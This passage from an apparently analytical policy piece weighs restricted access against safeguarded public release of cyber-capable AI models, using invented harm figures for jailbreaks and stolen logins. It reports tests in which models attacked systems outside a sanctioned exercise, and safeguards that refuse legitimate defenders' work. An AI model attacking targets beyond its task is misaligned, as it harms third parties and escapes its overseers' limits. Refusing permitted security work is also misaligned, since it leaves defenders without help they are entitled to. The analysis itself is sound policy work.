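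Even so, Astra always got into Zero Energy, while Sol never did. An attacker who obtained Astra without safeguards could try to break into a similar network for a few hundred dollars, with no human help during the attack. Anyone can buy Astra, so OpenAI relies on safeguards to prevent this. With GPT-6 Cyber, it relies much more on the list of approved customers. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results can't show how well either barrier works.

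### Which attackers each barrier stops better

Restricted access leaves less harm from a given type of attacker than safeguarded release when q, the chance of a leak, is smaller than s, the chance of a jailbreak. Safeguarded release did better in the earlier example, which set s at 20% for everyone. But skilled attackers are likely to be better at both jailbreaking and stealing logins, so this version lets s vary too. All the inputs are still invented.

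| Attackers | Extra harm with no barrier | q | s | Restricted access only | Safeguarded public release only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 270 | 1% | 5% | 3 | 14 |
| Organised | 540 | 10% | 20% | 54 | 108 |
| State-backed | 600 | 60% | 60% | 360 | 360 |
| Total | 1,410 | | | 417 | 482 |

Restriction now does slightly better. Safeguarded release would come out ahead only if state-backed attackers extracted less than about 49% of the uplift.

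Safeguarded public release may be harder for an intelligence agency to exploit than restricted access, because the agency is good at recruiting employees and breaking into suppliers, and neither skill helps it get past a classifier. Each jailbreak attempt also passes through the developer's servers, where someone may notice it. But the agency can buy ordinary accounts cheaply, replace the ones it loses and keep practising. It has fewer chances to practise infiltrating an approved organisation, and it risks exposure each time.

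For low-skill attackers, restricted access looks safer as long as resellers can't supply the restricted model. Harm from these attackers would also increase the most if the safeguards suddenly failed. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, while a stolen login helps only the people who have it. If a jailbreak raised s for low-skill attackers from 5% to 50% for a year, their extra harm would rise from about 14 units to 135.

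Fixing the safeguards quickly would prevent most of that increase. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the June directive. If a published jailbreak worked for three weeks, it would add about 7 units instead of 122, though attackers could keep using any exploits they had saved.

### What the version with fewer safeguards costs

Once a developer offers the public version, giving vetted users a more permissive one creates a second route for attackers. In the original example, this raised the extra harm from 282 units to 615. To offset this increase, approved defenders would have to prevent at least 333 more units of harm with the permissive version than they could with the public one. About 86% of the 333 units comes from state-backed attackers who obtain the permissive version.

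The risk of stolen logins is a strong reason to keep safeguards on capabilities that approved users don't need. A team that only analyses malware doesn't need help developing exploits, so a thief who steals its login shouldn't get that help either. Anthropic's lowest tier follows this principle.

Approved users may also lose some protection against the model itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was told only to complete a cyber exercise. With its classifiers off, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. In OpenAI's own test, however, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The two organisations used different scenarios, so both results could be right. Such attacks aren't misuse, but a defender who removes the classifiers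 removes one safeguard against them. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set.

### Who bears the cost of false refusals

At launch, Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. That is reassuring for most customers, but it is weak evidence of how often security workers are blocked. If 3% of sessions involved security work and Fable 5 blocked something in every one of them, 97% of sessions would still run normally.

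Other evidence suggests that defenders do run into the safeguards often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

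A blocked defender can still use Opus 4.8 for a good deal of useful work. Fable 5 is also supposed to help people fix flaws they already know about, which is what overstretched open-source maintainers most need. But it is supposed to block searches for flaws that other public models can't find. A small company checking its own code therefore can't use the public version for the task at which Mythos most outperforms older models, even though an attacker may find the same flaw some other way.

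Restricting access with no public version would be worse for that company, because it would also lose help with coding and patching. The company could apply for vetting, but to reduce false refusals for people who never apply, a developer has to judge them by their behaviour. OpenAI does this by applying stricter settings to high-risk accounts, which lets it be more lenient with everyone else. However, an honest penetration tester's requests look much like an attacker's, so the people who most need an exemption may be the first to get the stricter settings.
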